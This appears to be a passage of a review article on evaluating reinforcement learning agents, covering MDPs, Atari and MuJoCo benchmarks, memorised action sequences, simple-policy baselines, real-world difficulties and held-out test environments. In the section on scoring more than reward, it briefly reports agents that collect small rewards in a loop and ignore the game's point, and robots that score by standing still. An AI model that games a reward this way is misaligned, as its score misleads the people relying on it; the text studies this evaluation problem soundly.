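# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents for generalisation and long-horizon autonomy

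## Agents, environments and the usual way of scoring them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts on an environment, observes the result and receives numerical rewards. It learns to maximise its total reward. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat experts at Go and poker, and others that control the plasma in a fusion reactor (Jeen, 2024, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). Developers now also use it to train language models that write and run software.

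Researchers usually evaluate an agent by letting it learn in a simulator and then reporting its average score in that same simulator. That score doesn't show whether the agent would cope with a new building, run unattended for a month or do a job that somebody would pay for. Each of these needs its own kind of test.

### A robot that fetches a cup

A small robot has to bring a cup from a shelf to a desk. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards.

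A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the desk with an empty gripper or at the shelf holding the cup. The actions are driving, lining up the gripper and grasping. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Suppose a quick grasp picks up the cup 80% of the time and otherwise knocks it to the floor, where the robot can't reach it. If the robot first uses a step to line up its gripper, the grasp always works. The reward is 1 when the cup arrives at the desk and 0 on every other step.

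"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a worn gripper slips more often, its wear must be part of the state.

A real robot's camera doesn't show it the full state, because a kettle may be hiding the cup. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations and a rule for how states produce them. The agent has to choose its actions based on what it has observed, and Jeen explains that it often does better if it uses the history of observations and actions rather than just the latest image.

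The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. For example, a hasty policy is to drive, grasp and drive back, while a careful one adds lining up before the grasp. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to an end. A reset then puts everything back, with the cup on the shelf and the robot at the desk. This takes almost no effort in a simulator, but in a real kitchen somebody has to pick up the cup and put it back.

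The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The careful policy always gets 1, and the hasty one gets 0.8 on average. Often, though, a cup now is worth more than a cup later, and discounting expresses this by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the careful policy, whose reward comes on the fourth step, has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The hasty policy averages 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65. With γ = 0.7, the figures are 0.34 and 0.39, so the hasty policy has the higher return. Only the discount has changed, so a return means little to a reader who doesn't know it.

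Many algorithms discount rewards while they learn, even on tasks where delay doesn't matter. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise treating that discount as part of the agent and reporting the undiscounted return in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments.

Some tasks have no episodes. If the robot serves an office all year, the sum of its rewards grows without limit, so evaluators must either discount later rewards or average the reward per step. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an episodic MDP as having a maximum number of steps, and a continuing one as having a discount factor and no end. In a continuing task, the environment is not reset after a mistake such as dropping a cup.

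### Train in a simulator, score in the same simulator

Atari games gave the field its best-known version of the usual procedure. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wrapped an emulator of the Atari 2600 console in software that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent observes the screen, picks one of 18 joystick actions and receives the change in the game's score as its reward. An episode begins after a reset command and ends when the game is over or after five minutes of play. (Some games need a time limit. In Tennis, an agent that never serves can play forever.)

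Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent on each game for 5,000 episodes, then had it play 500 more with learning switched off. Its result was the average score over those 500 episodes. They ran each trial 30 times and averaged the results. On the game Zaxxon, their best learning method scored 3,365, compared with 0 for random play and 820 for a person who had never played Atari games.

They tuned settings such as the learning rate on five games and kept 50 others for the final test. One of their five methods did reasonably well on the first group and much worse on the second. However, the agent still learned each of the 50 games from scratch and was scored on the game it had just learned. The split therefore shows whether a learning method carries over to new games, but not whether a trained agent does.

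The other standard setting is the simulated robot. Many of these robots run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physics. Its developers first intended it for model-based control, which plans with an explicit model of the system. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), researchers began using it in 2015 for tasks that reward a simple robot for moving.

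*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) puts such tasks into a common form. In the benchmark tasks, each step earns between 0 and 1 and a test episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every score falls between 0 and 1,000. The "cheetah", a two-legged runner, earns its speed divided by 10 metres per second, up to a maximum of 1, so a steady 5 metres per second scores about 500. Starting positions vary between episodes so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a routine.

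These control tasks have no natural end. The notional goal is a high average reward over an unlimited run, but unlimited returns are difficult to measure, so Tassa and colleagues use the 1,000-step episode as a proxy. An agent's walking score therefore comes from many short walks, each with a fresh start.

In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) brought Atari games, MuJoCo robots and other environments under one interface with two main commands. "Reset" draws a starting state and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. They define final performance as the average reward per episode after learning is over, and they want researchers to also report sample complexity, which is how much experience the agent needed. They point out that anyone with enough computing power can raise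 final performance, which turns the comparison into one of computing budgets.

All this is still common practice. *V-Simba* (2026), on learning control from images, reports results on 18 Control Suite tasks and leaves out the easy group because its tasks are not challenging enough. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) covers 20 tasks from a newer version of the suite that runs on GPUs.

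A benchmark suite is a collection of environments with a fixed scoring rule. People built these suites to compare learning algorithms quickly and in a way that others could repeat. Speed matters because, as Jeen notes, agents typically need billions of interactions to solve a hard problem, which would take hundreds of years in the physical world. The Atari emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the real console. To make comparisons repeatable, Brockman and colleagues promised to give an environment a new version number whenever it changed. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the successor to Gym, still name the lack of standardisation as an obstacle to research.

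Researchers also chose tasks with the aim of ranking algorithms. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives three reasons for using Atari games: they are varied, they challenge people, and an independent party designed them, so experimenters couldn't design them to favour a particular method. Tassa and colleagues ran learning agents on every control task and adjusted its design until the physics was stable and at least one agent could solve it. They put tasks that no agent solved into a separate set. This makes sense for ranking algorithms, since a task that every agent fails can't be used to distinguish between them, but not for finding out whether a robot is ready for work.

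### One algorithm or one policy

Each of the 30 Atari trials produced a different trained agent, and the published figure is an average over all of them, so it describes the algorithm rather than any one agent. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with fixed settings to the subspecies the rat comes from.

Suppose a company trains the cup robot 30 times with different random seeds. In 15 runs the policy delivers every cup, and in the other 15 it delivers 60% of them. The algorithm's average score is 80%, but the company installs only one policy, which delivers either 100% or 60%. Patterson and colleagues found two-peaked results like these when DQN, a widely used algorithm, learned Mountain Car, a small textbook task.

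*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) separates variation in performance during training from variation afterwards. It measures how much performance fluctuates within a training run and differs between runs, then how much a fixed policy's performance varies from one attempt to the next once training is over.

People deploying an agent usually want to know how one fixed policy will perform. Whoever installs a robot has a single set of learned parameters, and the other 29 sets matter only if they plan to retrain. The average may also be the wrong summary. For an agent that lands a helicopter, Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting the worst case, since the helicopter should never crash.

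Sometimes the policy keeps learning after deployment, which again changes what to measure. Pan and colleagues argue that repeated resetting and retraining is impractical in real robotics and software deployments, so these need an agent that adapts as it goes. Offline evaluation freezes the policy at intervals and runs test episodes to estimate how the agent would perform if learning stopped there. Online evaluation counts the rewards the agent collects while it learns. Patterson and colleagues warn that the two learning curves can look alike. But if a robot breaks ten cups in its first week of learning, only the online figure includes them.

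### Agents built on language models

A language model by itself answers a prompt with text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a model used for single answers keeps no persistent goals and doesn't act directly on other systems. A language-model agent acts through tools over many steps. It might search a folder, edit a file, run the tests, read the error and try again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory and runs the loop of action and observation.

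The vocabulary of the cup robot carries over without much strain.

| | Cup robot | Atari game | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | positions of robot and cup | contents of the console's memory | files, running programs, conversation so far |
| Observation | camera image | screen | output of the last command |
| Action | drive, line up, grasp | one of 18 joystick actions | a command or an edit |
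| Reward | 1 for a delivered cup | change in score | 1 if the finished work passes its tests |
| Episode | one fetch | one game, five minutes at most | one attempt at one task |
| Reset | cup on shelf, robot at desk | restart of the game | fresh files, empty conversation |

Reinforcement learning is now a main part of training language models, though its early uses involved hardly any environment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences among answers, the model sees one prompt, writes one response and gets one reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a single-step MDP and contrasts it with agents that act many times in a POMDP.

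The unit of action also changes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats each token, or fragment of a word, as an action when a model reasons towards a single answer, and each whole turn as an action when the model interacts with an environment. *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework, likewise treats each round of interaction as one transition. In the tool-use and coding tasks of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent, like the cup robot, gets a goal in plain language and a single reward at the end for completing it.

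People who test language-model agents use different terms for some of these concepts. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, the code that scores it a grader, and the full record of it a transcript. A trial is an episode, and a grader serves as the reward function, whether or not anyone trains on its output.

Atari has no close counterpart to the harness, which determines what a model gets to observe. A policy chooses actions based on what it has observed, so the same model in a different harness counts as a different policy for evaluation, and a score belongs to the model and harness together. In a post on long coding sessions, Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects results, and describes a version with separate planning, generating and evaluating agents that built whole applications over several hours, though this is a developer's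 account of its own system.

### Generalisation, autonomy and realism

Generalisation is how well a policy performs in conditions it didn't train on, such as another kitchen, another shelf or an unfamiliar code base. Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to keep working, or to finish a long task, without a person rescuing, resetting or correcting the agent. Realism is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble the work the agent is supposed to do.

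An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A cup robot might succeed on 99% of fetches across 500 unseen simulated kitchens, with a reset after each attempt. It generalises very well. Without resets, however, the first dropped cup would end the day's work. If fetches succeed or fail independently, the robot's chance of completing 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A different robot has learned to pick up what it drops and recharge itself, and it runs unaided for a month in one office. But if someone moves the shelf by a metre, its gripper closes on nothing. A third has shown that it can carry a full mug of hot coffee past real people. This is a highly realistic test, but the robot always takes the same mug from the same shelf, and it makes one trip at a time with an engineer standing by.

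An agent can also generalise and act autonomously in a simulated world that is too simple. A robot might serve thousands of varied simulated kitchens for simulated months, but if every cup were rigid, dry and empty, we would still not know whether it could carry coffee. Jeen argues that, for most real problems, a perfect simulator is too expensive to build, one learned from data is only approximately right, and even small differences between simulation and reality can make conventional methods fail.

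## Deciding what a standard benchmark score can tell you

Readers who see that an agent scored 3,500 on an Atari game, or 900 out of 1,000 on a walking task, usually want to know more, such as whether the agent has learned a real skill or whether the same algorithm would work on their own problem. Several research groups have shown how a high score can mislead on these points. Most of their experiments can also be used to check someone else's score.

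### Memorised actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and at first the Arcade Learning Environment had none either. Each game began in the same state every time, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an algorithm, the Brute, that records the sequences of moves it has tried, replays the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, it scored 6,909 on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 on Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN. It did worse than DQN on the other three games in the test. But in an earlier comparison, under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

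The remedy, called sticky actions, is to give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This delays new actions by a third of a frame on average, which hardly affects an agent that responds to the screen but ruins a memorised sequence. The Brute's score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN still scored 3,123 and 687.

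Other remedies work less well than sticky actions. Many researchers make the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start, but the game is still deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is too harsh for games such as Q\*bert, where one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. So a reader of an Atari score should check for sticky actions and not settle for random starts.

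Newer benchmarks can have a similar weakness. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five simulated benchmarks for robot arms. In one, CALVIN, the blocks on a table can start anywhere within a certain range during training, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the team drew new positions from the training range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 tasks completed out of five.

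### Simple policies

The simulated MuJoCo robots have several joints to coordinate, and their feet keep hitting and leaving the ground. Most researchers controlled them with neural networks that had thousands of parameters. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) instead tried a linear policy, which sets the force at each joint to a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. It scored 3,651 on the one-legged Hopper, compared with a published 3,668 for a neural network, and 6,440 on the Humanoid, compared with 6,482. A slightly richer policy beat the published networks on five of six robots.

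Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the learning as well. Their method starts with a table of weights M and draws N random nudges δ₁ to δ_N. It runs the robot once with each nudge added and once with it subtracted, then moves the weights towards the nudges that raised the return r:

M ← M + (α/N) Σₖ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ

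Here ν sets the size of the nudges and α the size of the step. With a few refinements, such as rescaling the sensor readings, the method reached an average score of more than 11,500 on the Humanoid, the highest in the literature at the time. It also needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method.

Mania and colleagues also noticed that the Humanoid robot earns 5 points on every step that it doesn't fall over, so it can collect nearly 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. Another group had used 2,500 as its threshold for success, which a robot could reach without walking. Even most of a score of 6,440 could be earned by standing still.

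An agent can score fairly well on some locomotion benchmarks even without sensors. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) drove each joint with a simple repeating wave whose shape they tuned in advance, and gave the robot no feedback. Across five MuJoCo tasks, these waves did about as well as PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, but worse than another, soft actor-critic (SAC).

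The team also tested SAC and the waves on a real, cat-sized four-legged robot. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55 for the waves, but slower on the real robot, at 0.04 against 0.36. It had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors couldn't follow well. The comparison puts SAC at a disadvantage, because the team deliberately left out the usual measures for helping a policy work on hardware, such as varying the simulator during training. Even so, anyone who chose between the two by simulated speed would have picked the slower one for the real robot.

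When a simple policy matches a complicated one on a benchmark, the score is poor evidence for whatever the complicated one is supposed to add. Jiang and colleagues make this point about LIBERO, a popular robot benchmark in which the policy has to follow written instructions. They built a small model that can't read and instead looks up each task by its number. It still came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four parts. They compare this to passing a written driving test by memorising the answers. Passing doesn't prove that someone can drive, though many people who pass can.

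Simple policies do not score this well on every benchmark. The same model scored 19% on RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark where the best published result was 79%. The MuJoCo tasks also separate some methods clearly. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, Mania and colleagues' random search scored 5,024, less than half of SAC's roughly 11,500. It is therefore useful to check what a well-tuned simple policy scores on the same task, and to be suspicious if nobody has tried one.

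Rajeswaran and colleagues also pushed their robots. In the standard tasks, each attempt starts in nearly the same position, and some end as soon as the robot falls. A walker that did very well under these rules fell over after a small push and couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn when they pointed it the wrong way. They then redesigned the tasks so that the walker sometimes started on the ground, for example, and adjusted the reward to match. Policies trained this way could get up and resist pushes that they had never met in training. (An agent can also overfit to the particular levels it trains on, which is a separate problem.)

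### Different versions of the same task

The two popular suites of simulated robots, Gym and DeepMind's, both include a Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained the same algorithms on both versions, with 30 random seeds for each. The DeepMind version has an extra joint and caps the reward at 1 per step. It also lets an episode continue after the robot falls, whereas the Gym version ends it.

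These differences changed the conclusions. On the Gym version, two algorithms that plan with a learned model of the environment did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, neither earned any reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. The rule about falling seemed the most likely cause, so the team removed it from the Gym version. One of the two model-based algorithms got worse, but the other and SAC scored about the same as before. So that rule can't be the main explanation, and the paper doesn't offer another. A newer model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version, so the problem isn't common to all model-based methods.

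A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without any reward by finding behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its developers had reported a range of lively movements on the Gym version of Hopper, but on the DeepMind version, the Hopper fell into various poses and stayed still. A researcher's conclusions about what DIAYN learns would therefore depend on which version they used.

Atari has this problem too, though it often comes from settings rather than different games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that DQN's performance can change a great deal when an episode ends with the loss of one life rather than the end of the game. Two common software libraries use the first rule by default and two use the second. The ranking of DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, also changed dramatically when Castro compared them on different subsets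 of the Atari games.

A win on one version of the Hopper task shows only that the method wins on that version, so a reader should look for the exact version and settings behind a score, and for results on a second suite.

### Invented benchmarks and deployed systems

Mannor and Tamar (2023) argue in *Towards Deployable RL* that the problem goes beyond faulty tasks. They think researchers have fitted their methods to made-up benchmarks, and that progress on these has little to do with practical value. They point out that the best methods for Atari are now very different from the best methods for MuJoCo. They also point out that a network trained on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark is useful for many other jobs, while a policy that plays Breakout is useful only for playing Breakout.

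Their second complaint is that benchmarks leave out most of the work of building a real system. Researchers mostly compete on how little experience their algorithms need. In practice, computation can be cheap compared with engineers' time, and a company also cares whether it can test the system, debug it and connect it to everything else. The standard interface comes with observations, actions and rewards already defined, but Mannor and Tamar say that defining these is often a critical part of the job.

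They add that results depend on who has the most computing power and tuning skill, and that papers almost never report failures. They propose replacing benchmarks with "challenges", which are problems that matter to a field outside reinforcement learning and have a measure of real progress that applies to any method. Papers would also state a "weight class" for the computing power behind each result.

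This opinion piece deliberately gives no examples or references for its criticisms, but some later evidence supports them. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several general algorithms across 118 environments. DreamerV3 did best on Atari but struggled by comparison on the other benchmarks. But the paper's own algorithm, MR.Q, was the strongest overall on the simulated robots and beat DQN and Rainbow on Atari, using one group of settings throughout, so researchers can use the old benchmarks to look for general methods. According to *Building2Building* (2026), a newer benchmark aimed at real-world uses, it remains unclear whether such gains extend beyond games and robots.

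### Nine difficulties of real systems

Mannor and Tamar describe in general terms what benchmarks leave out. A group at Google and DeepMind had already listed nine specific difficulties in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues added eight of them to standard Control Suite tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. For most of the tests they trained D4PG and DMPO, two leading algorithms of the time.

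| Difficulty | Example | Effect in the simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few samples on the live system | Robot time is expensive | D4PG lost less reward than DMPO while learning, on all four tasks |
| Delays | A treatment may take months to show its effect | Late observations and actions soon lowered scores; late rewards mattered much less, except for the humanoid |
| Many possible states and actions | A recommender chooses among millions of items | Irrelevant extra readings did little harm on three of the four tasks |
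| Safety constraints | A motor must stay below a certain speed | Agents that ignored the limits broke them more often as the limits tightened |
| Partial observation and gradual change | Joints wear out and sensors fail | Stuck or dropped sensors lowered scores; changes to the robot's body made some trained policies fail completely |
| Several goals at once | An operator wants speed but also low energy use | More weight on safety reduced violations, but too much ruined the main task |
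| Acting in real time | A website needs an answer within milliseconds | Scores fell when the agent could choose a new action only every few steps |
| Learning from logs | A hospital has records but can't experiment freely | One algorithm reached a decent level on two of the four tasks; D4PG failed on all of them |
| Explainable policies | Doctors need to understand a recommendation | No experiment |

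Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also combined mild versions of most of the difficulties. Observations and actions arrived three steps late, for instance, and each sensor had a 1% chance of dropping out for a step. The algorithms could still get close to their best scores with any one of these alone, but combining them cut D4PG's score from 934 to 103 on the humanoid, from 983 to 514 on the walker, and from 999 to 788 on the four-legged robot, which is the most stable. At the medium setting, scores were 270 or lower on every task.

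The agents trained under these conditions from the start, so their scores dropped because they had trouble learning, not because the conditions were new to them. But the team had tuned both algorithms for the clean tasks, and neither was designed for delays or broken sensors, so a method built for these problems might do much better. The experiment shows that you can infer very little from a score of 934 on the clean task about the score on a slightly messier one. It doesn't show how any particular real machine would behave, because the delays and faults were simulated too.

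Real delays can be large. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a joystick. About 165 milliseconds pass between a picture appearing and the joystick responding, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose an action. At the console's 60 frames per second, that is about ten frames, whereas the usual emulator pauses the game until the agent acts.

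Readers judging a reported score can best use the list by checking which difficulties apply to their own system. If its sensors are reliable and it responds within one step, a clean benchmark leaves out less of what the agent will face. If three or four of the difficulties apply, readers should test those difficulties together.

### Scoring more than reward

One response is to keep the standard tasks but measure more than the return. In the University of Sheffield doctoral thesis *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Nkhumise (2026) proposes also comparing algorithms on exploration, robustness and long-term consequences.

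Exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to find better ones. Nkhumise treats learning as a path through the space of possible policies and measures it in two ways. "Effort of sequential learning" is the relative distance an algorithm travels before it finds the best policy. "Optimal movement ratio" is the fraction of its movements that reduced the gap between its reward and the best policy's. Two algorithms could end with the same score but differ on these measures, because one took a fairly direct path and the other wandered.

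The thesis treats generalisation less directly. Nkhumise says it can be difficult to measure, and instead studies the complexity of tasks and robustness, which an algorithm needs to generalise. To assess long-term consequences, Nkhumise looks at the total reward and watches what the trained agent does. Nkhumise applies the whole scheme to algorithms for a robot arm.

There is a good case for watching the agent. When Mania and colleagues ran their method with 100 random seeds, some of the Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warns that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a person would see as the point of the game. Anybody watching would notice this at once, but the score alone would look excellent.

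The exploration measures describe how an algorithm learns, so they help only a team that plans to retrain. Robustness and behaviour also matter for a finished policy, but someone has to decide which disturbances to test and what counts as behaving well, and people may disagree.

### What controlled tasks are good for

Defenders of standard benchmarks can accept nearly all of this evidence, because most of it came from standard benchmarks. The Brute's collapse is convincing because the games stayed the same and only the sticky actions changed. Voelcker and colleagues could rule out the cause they most suspected by switching off a single rule. Nobody can isolate one change as cleanly on a real robot, because its joints wear and its battery runs down between trials.

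*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) collects small experiments, each designed to investigate a core capability of an agent. The cause of a failure on one of these is easier to identify than the cause of a low score on a big, complicated game.

Simulated tasks are also easy to repeat. Mania and colleagues used 100 seeds per task, whereas Raffin and colleagues tested on their real robot for ten five-second episodes. Even in simulation, though, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that rigorous comparisons often require too much computation. The tasks do reveal real differences that matter when choosing an algorithm. On the game Centipede, an older method called Sarsa reached a much higher score than DQN early in training but then lost it, while DQN's score was lower but steadier.

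Castro gives the fullest recent defence of the Atari games as a benchmark. Castro cites their variety and independent design, and adds that reviewers know them well and researchers can extend them, for example by hiding part of the screen. Castro concedes that agents already beat people after less than two hours of play and that scores hardly improve any more, but argues that the games are meant to help researchers understand why algorithms work, since nobody wanted a superhuman Atari player for its own sake. Castro therefore recommends that papers report results game by game and stop competing over the average.

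This fully answers the criticism about memorised actions, because researchers found the flaw and fixed it, and a reader can check whether a paper used the fix. It also answers the criticism about simple policies well. The tasks take little compute, so there is little excuse for leaving out a comparison with a simple policy, and some tasks clearly need more than a linear policy.

It does less well on the two Hoppers. Controlled experiments can help explain why the results differ, but an engineer can't use them to determine which Hopper is more like the machine in the workshop. Testing on many varied tasks makes a fluke less likely, but the ranking of DQN and Rainbow still depended on which Atari games Castro included.

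The defence mostly fails to answer Mannor and Tamar's criticism. If benchmarks exist to help researchers understand algorithms, then a high score was never meant to show that a system is ready for use, which is close to Mannor and Tamar's own complaint. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues offer a partial solution by turning the difficulties of real systems into controlled tasks that anyone can download. But somebody still has to measure the delays and faults in the real system to know which settings to use.

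The table below applies these checks to some claims that people commonly base on a benchmark score.

| Claim | Can a standard score support it? |
|---|---|
| This policy earns this return in this environment | Yes, if the report gives the version, settings and rules for ending an episode |
| Algorithm A learns this task better than algorithm B | Yes, given enough runs and equal care in tuning |
| The policy responds to what it observes | Only if the test has randomness throughout, such as sticky actions |
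| The task calls for a sophisticated method | Only if a well-tuned simple policy scores much lower |
| Algorithm A is better in general | No; the ranking may change with the suite, the version or the choice of games |
| The policy behaves as its designers intended | No; somebody has to watch it |
| The policy will cope with delays, faulty sensors or a push | No, unless the test included them |
| The system is ready for use | No |

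## Separating test environments from training environments

Evaluators test a policy in environments kept out of training to find out whether it generalises, for example whether a robot can work in kitchens other than the one it trained in. Other branches of machine learning routinely hold out test data in the same way.

### Families of environments

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such tests with a contextual Markov decision process (MDP), an idea they adapt from earlier work. This is an MDP with an added context c, which specifies one environment from a family. For the cup robot, the context might be the layout of the kitchen and the friction of its floor. In a video game, it might be the random seed the software uses to generate a level.

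At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context from a probability distribution p(c), which stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the reward, but not the available actions. The agent may or may not observe its context. The cup robot, for instance, can see the layout of the kitchen but can only find out how slippery the floor is by driving on it.

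Many practical problems fit this description. In medicine, each patient is a context because patients react differently to the same treatment, so treating a new patient means generalising to a new context.

The evaluator chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The score of a policy π on a set C is its expected return, averaged over the contexts in the set:

R(π, C) = Σ p(c) R(π, c), summed over every c in C

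Here R(π, c) is the expected return in context c, and the probabilities are rescaled so that they add up to 1 within the set. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two scores:

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no further training in the test contexts. A policy with memory may still adapt within an episode, for example by slowing a robot down after its wheels slip.

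Separating test environments from training environments does not guarantee that generalisation is possible. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone could design a family of environments in which the training environments teach an agent nothing useful about the others. Every method has to assume some resemblance between the training environments and the rest of the family.

### Reporting the score and the gap

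Suppose two agents learn to fetch cups in the same training kitchens and are then tested in kitchens they have never seen. Agent A succeeds in 92% of its attempts in the training kitchens and 61% in the held-out ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. Agent B succeeds in 60% and 58%, a gap of 2 points. A does better in both sets of kitchens, so ranking the agents by gap would favour the worse one. Reporting only A's training score would also be misleading, because it overstates how often A succeeds in unfamiliar kitchens.

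The held-out score is enough to choose between A and B if there were enough runs to show that the difference of three percentage points isn't luck. The training score helps explain the result. A has learned habits that work only in its training kitchens, so training in more varied kitchens might help. B has a more basic problem, since it often fails even in the kitchens where it trained.

The gap can be misleading in other ways. A policy that acts at random usually has a gap of about zero. If the held-out kitchens are easier, even a policy that generalises badly can have a small or negative gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

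They do see a case for preferring an agent like B, because its performance is less likely to drop after deployment. With these numbers that is a poor reason, since A still performs better after its drop. It would be a stronger reason if the robot were going somewhere even less like the training kitchens, where A's performance might drop further.

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that choosing algorithms by their training performance, which was standard at the time, failed to pick the ones that generalised best.

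### Choosing the contexts

Evaluators can create a family of environments by random generation or by controlling individual factors. With random generation, software turns a seed into a whole level, and the researcher chooses only the seed. This is an easy way to get thousands of varied levels, and 21 of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey use it. However, if an agent fails on a third of the new levels, the researcher can't tell from the seeds what those levels have in common. With controlled factors, a researcher can change only the friction, for example, to find out whether it is the problem. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that the researcher sets the factors of interest and a generator fills in the rest.

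A claim that an agent generalises also means little without a list of what changed between training and testing, because an agent that copes with new colours may still fail on a slippery floor. In the same survey, 42 environments varied the starting state, such as the layout of a level, and 29 varied what the agent observes, such as colours. Only 19 varied the dynamics, probably because that takes more engineering.

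The next choice is the number of training contexts. At one extreme, the agent trains on every level the generator can produce except a few held back for testing. This tests little more than whether the agent has memorised levels, but Kirk and colleagues think it should be the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning. Training on a small set, such as 200 levels, is a harder test because the agent must work out from a few examples what all the levels share. Training on a single context is harder still, and researchers mostly try it when only the appearance of the environment changes.

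Finally, the evaluator decides where the test contexts lie in relation to the training ones.

| Test contexts | Example for the cup robot | What success can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| From the same range | Train on floors with friction from 0.5 to 1.0, test on other floors in that range | The agent hasn't just memorised its training floors |
| Between training values | Train on 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.8 to 1.0, test on 0.6 | It can fill in a range that it skipped |
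| New combinations | Train on slippery floors with light cups and rough floors with heavy cups, test on slippery floors with heavy cups | It can combine conditions that it has met only separately |
| Beyond training values | Train on 0.5 to 1.0, test on 0.2 | It can handle a more extreme condition than any in training |

The tests generally get harder from top to bottom. The hardest case is a new value of something with no natural order, such as a type of object the agent has never met. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning method to cope with unseen values like these, and think it would need prior knowledge or some way to adapt. A low score on them is therefore weaker evidence of a badly trained agent than a low score on values from the training range.

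### How many levels agents needed

In 2018, several groups began to measure how much agents memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested agents on randomly generated mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that the study found agents could memorise many specific mazes, and that sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent this. An agent that watches the screen can still recognise a familiar maze and recall the way out.

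An agent that memorises its training environment can fail in others. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained policies on a single level of a game based on Zelda. The policies scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

Cobbe and colleagues then measured how many training levels an agent needs in order to generalise. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the far left and has to reach a coin on the far right without hitting an obstacle. A seed determines each level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The team repeated the experiment five times with new training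 sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes.

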